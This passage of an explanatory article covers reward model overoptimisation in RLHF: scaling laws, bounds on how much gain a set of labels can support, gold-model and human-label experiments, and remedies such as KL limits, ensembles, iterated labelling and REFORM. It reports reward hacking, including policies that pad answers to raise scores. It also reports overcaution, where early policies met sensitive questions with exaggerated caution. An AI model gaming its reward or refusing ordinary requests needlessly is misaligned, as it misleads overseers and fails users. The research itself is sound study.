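The effect of dataset size was less clear. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data didn't help at all. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean pattern as the dataset grew, so developers can't use these results to predict how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model trained on a given number of labels.

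Quality also falls under heavy optimisation with methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to win rates judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

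### How much gain can the labels support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the missing rule from a simple model. Every response has an independent true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability $p$. The dataset contains $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing which responses are good, and the KL budget is $K$. However a developer turns the labels into a policy, its average gain over the starting policy satisfies

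$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. If $K$ is 2 and the logarithm is 8, more labels can't raise the ceiling, but a larger budget can.

The proof bounds the gain once by the budget and once by the data. For the budget, a general inequality limits how much an average can change when a policy moves by a KL divergence of $K$. For any $t>0$,

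$$t\,\Delta\;\le\;K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the quality of a response from the starting policy and $\mu$ is the average quality. Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The labels can at most identify the best of these $2pM$ or so responses, and the best of $k$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean.

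Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. A developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, has labellers compare every pair, and selects the highest-ranked response the budget allows. When the budget and dataset are both large, the gain is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt M)\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, this is below the ceiling by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. The result also holds when labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because each response appears in so many comparisons that the noise averages out.

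Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about $\log N-1$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most doubling N. This advice gives only a rate of growth, so a developer can't use it to choose N. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the data term is 8.7 in the upper bound but only 2.0 in the construction, which correspond to N of about 16,000 and about 20. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either.

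In the theorem's construction, each response's score is its expected quality given the labels, so a policy with a higher average score also has higher average quality. Too large a budget is therefore wasteful but doesn't lower quality. Quality can fall only if the scores contain errors that the best possible use of the labels would have avoided. Trained reward models do contain such errors, but the theorem doesn't cover them, so the evidence for limiting the budget comes from experiments.

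### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and split these into 300 pairs. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-N with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tested tilting, which reweights the same responses using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

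To make noisy labels, they sampled each choice using the Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then fitted the peak gain with $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$. The table gives the share of the variation this curve explains.

| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | No noise | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
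| 1.7 billion | No noise | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | No noise | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The returns to data are therefore very small. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The gain can rise by a different percentage because the fitted curve has a free constant $a$. Whatever the value of $a$, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

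The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root. For the smallest model, a curve in $\log M$ explains 99.0% of the variation without noise, against 99.2% for the square-root version, and the $\log M$ curve fits slightly better with noisy labels. But tests on the two larger models without noise favour the square root. The choice affects planning because the second improvement would take 150 million comparisons under the plain logarithm and 1.2 billion under the square root.

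The theory also explains less of this result than the close fit suggests. It treats the qualities of different responses as independent, so a label gives no information about responses outside its pair. If every response appears in only one comparison, as in the experiment, the labels show which response won each pair but not how the winners rank against each other. The average winner is only $0.56\sigma$ better than the mean, however many pairs there are. The test responses also never appeared in the training comparisons. The reward models must therefore have improved with data by learning features that responses share, which the theory represents only loosely, through $p$.

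Two features of the design limit what a developer can conclude from the results. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the set of 600 comparisons covered only two prompts, and the curve doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts. They also used the gold scores to find the best N for each reward model. A developer has no gold scores and would have to find the peak another way.

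### What gold-model experiments leave out

A gold-model experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, a policy that learns to pad its answers will keep raising its gold score while users get worse responses.

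The labels in these experiments are also unusually easy to learn from. Gao and colleagues' gold model made no labelling errors. In the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, label flips are independent and fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, and the better response always has more than an even chance of winning. A single set of scores explains every choice probability, so collecting more labels averages out the noise. More labels would not correct a bias that labellers share, or settle which of two groups with different tastes the score should follow.

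The gold model that stands in for human judges may also be too easy to imitate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the reward models under test, because human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture. But both are language models trained in similar ways, and Gao and colleagues warn that such models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person.

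### Curves measured with people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an experiment with real labellers. OpenAI's researchers trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average score, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues later saw much the same pattern with a gold model, so at least these two findings don't result from using a gold model in place of labellers.

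One of the summarisation policies reached a KL divergence of 250, much further than in the best-of-N experiments. Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of 8 with 8,192 draws and would need about $10^{109}$ draws to reach 250. A law fitted to best-of-N results may therefore be a poor guide to long reinforcement-learning runs, even after allowing for how differently the two methods use KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues had labellers compare versions of Anthropic's policy from different stages of training. The policy improved considerably, but by less than the reward model predicted. They also report that overoptimisation made some early policies respond to almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, and recommend therapy to people who expressed the slightest displeasure. When collecting data on harmful requests, Anthropic had asked labellers to pick the more harmful of two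 responses, so the policy could learn what to avoid but had few examples of an excellent reply to learn from.

A cheaper way to check for over-optimisation is to score the policy with a second reward model, which requires no new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two models agreed early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first. This gap was smaller for larger reward models. The check can miss errors that both models learn, so their agreement doesn't prove that the policy is improving.

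Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use people's ratings to forecast the curve before any optimisation. When several people have rated the same items, and a KL-penalised policy moves by a small KL divergence $K$, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

$$A\sqrt K+BK,\qquad A=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $B$ measures how the curve bends. The expression has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. Its first term is $\rho$ times $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the upper limit on the gain that Aouad and colleagues derive for the budget. Gentle optimisation against a reward model with a correlation of 0.7 therefore achieves about 70% of that limit.

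Suppose labellers share a liking for some style and choose by quality plus that liking, where the two are unrelated and vary equally. Even with unlimited labels of this kind, the learned score has a correlation of only 0.71 with quality. At small optimisation budgets, a policy optimised against that score therefore misses about 29% of the possible gain in quality.

Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items in several datasets and used them to predict the gain on the rest. For summaries, they treated one person's ratings as the score and other people's as the truth. The average gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 was 0.215 points, and the prediction was off by 0.017, or by 0.031 without the $B$ term. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012.

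These forecasts cover only very gentle optimisation. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of about 0.19, beyond the range the researchers checked. For these tests, they reweighted existing texts and didn't train a policy. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, it achieved about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence, as measured by a second reward model. No published experiment seems to have tested the square-root-log law with human labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave this to future work.

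### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty is the usual protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, while a penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this could depend on their training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more favourable account, in which a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance but may require more training steps.

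Bai and colleagues subtracted only 0.001 points from the reward per unit of KL divergence. Their policies usually stayed below 100 units, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, the developer has to decide when to stop.

For best-of-N, the developer has to choose N. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* suggests plotting the true score of the selected response against the number of draws, on prompts where the true score is known. It then compares the curve's peak with its value at 32 draws. A gap between them reveals overoptimisation, but 32 draws correspond to a KL divergence of only 2.5, so the test cannot detect overoptimisation that begins beyond that point.

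Other measures of distance penalise large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL divergence does. In Gans's example, a policy that always produces the rare, overrated response has a KL divergence of only 3.9 but a chi-squared divergence (the average ratio of new to old probability, minus one) of 49. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a version of best-of-N with a chi-squared penalty and proved that it does as well as any method can when the reward model has a small squared error. However, Sriraman and Block report that ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice, or did as well with fewer samples.

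Sriraman and Block suspect that the earlier theory used the wrong measures. They judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its response is better than one from the starting policy, and a reward model by how often it misorders two typical responses. They prove that, by these standards, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and the chi-squared version can be arbitrarily worse than their variant. This variant penalises only the part of a response's probability that exceeds $M$ times its probability under the starting policy ($M$ is a limit the developer sets, not the number of comparisons). They prove that the variant's performance doesn't decline as N grows.

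In Gans's example, if no response may become more than four times as common as it was before optimisation, the bad response can rise from 2% to at most 8%. The policy produces the best response the rest of the time, so its average quality is 0.86 however many samples it draws, compared with 0.47 for best-of-100. But with a limit of 50, the policy could produce only the bad response, so the developer still has to choose a number, but it is the limit instead of N. A good win rate also doesn't guarantee good average quality, because a policy can win most comparisons and occasionally produce something disastrous.

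### Distrusting uncertain scores

Pessimism reduces a response's score when the labels provide little evidence about it. Suppose a common kind of response scores 1.5 with a margin of error of 0.2, and a rare kind scores 2.0 with a margin of 1.5. Ordinary optimisation favours the rare kind. Pessimistic optimisation compares the lower ends of the ranges, 1.3 and 0.5, and favours the common kind. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy works this way, and it needs data that cover the responses a good policy would choose. In their linear model, the margin can be calculated from the features in the training pairs, but it is harder to estimate for a large network that adjusts its own features, because no such formula is available.

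An ensemble is a rough substitute, because separately trained reward models tend to give different scores where the labels don't determine the score. Developers can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. If five models each independently overrate one response in a thousand, all five overrate the same response about once in $10^{15}$ cases, so the lowest score is almost never badly inflated. But if all five learned to favour confident answers from the same labels, they overrate the same responses, and the ensemble doesn't protect against that error.

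*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles in the gold-model setting. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded, writing in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles are still used, and the October 2026 study of AI explanations trained a policy against the average of five models. Taking the average protects less well against one large error than taking the minimum. If one of five models overrates a response by 5 points and the other four are accurate, the average still overrates it by 1.

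### Labelling the policy's own responses

Developers can collect new data on the responses the policy now produces, instead of keeping the policy close to the original data. Bai and colleagues trained a policy, had labellers compare its responses, retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons, and repeated the process.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies with the same settings and equally large datasets. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, plus 15,000 comparisons of best-of-N responses and 15,000 comparisons of responses from trained policies. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. This is probably the best evidence for any of these remedies, because people judged the final result.

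Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gold score rises by an extra

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

The assumption becomes implausible at the extreme, because taking every stage to its own peak would multiply the total gain by $k$, and the gain would grow without limit as $k$ increased. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that later stages are harder. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from early models, 70% on those selected by best-of-N and 67% on those from trained policies. Accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart.

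New labels can also be more informative because developers choose the pairs after seeing earlier results. Aouad and colleagues' construction fixes every pair in advance, and 300,000 comparisons are then enough to rank about 775 responses. If labellers made no mistakes, a knockout tournament, in which winners are compared with each other, could find the best of 300,001 responses with the same number of comparisons.

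Training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which reduces the variety of the new data. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting responses from several versions of the policy at once. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator updated in turn may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is likely when the same labellers judge every round, because they will probably miss in the next round whatever they missed in the first.

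### Training on responses the model misjudges

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. REFORM generates good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high. For the good responses, a policy trained on the labellers' preferences proposes likely next words, and REFORM repeatedly picks ones that lower the score. For the bad responses, a policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the words, and REFORM picks ones that raise the score. If a new good response scores below the original bad one, or a new bad response scores above the original good one, REFORM adds it to the training data in a correctly labelled pair.

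The researchers applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, which enlarged the datasets by about 10%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The new reward models were more robust on average when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust when they capitalised harmful words. An AI judge rated policies trained or selected with the new reward model on the safety dataset as good as before or slightly less harmful.

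These tests don't show how far REFORM moves the point at which quality peaks. The best-of-N test used only 16 draws and the reinforcement-learning run stopped early, so both may have ended before quality began to fall. Pathmanathan and Huang also acknowledge that a search through possible texts can't find every error.

The method also depends on the original labels. It assumes that a policy trained on labellers' preferences writes good responses, and no person checks the rewritten ones. If labellers wrongly prefer confident answers, that policy will write confident answers, and REFORM will train the reward model to score them higher wherever it scores them lower than the labellers' preferences imply. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending the rewritten responses to people for another round of labelling. This would catch responses that had changed from good to bad, but not a bias that the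 new labellers share.
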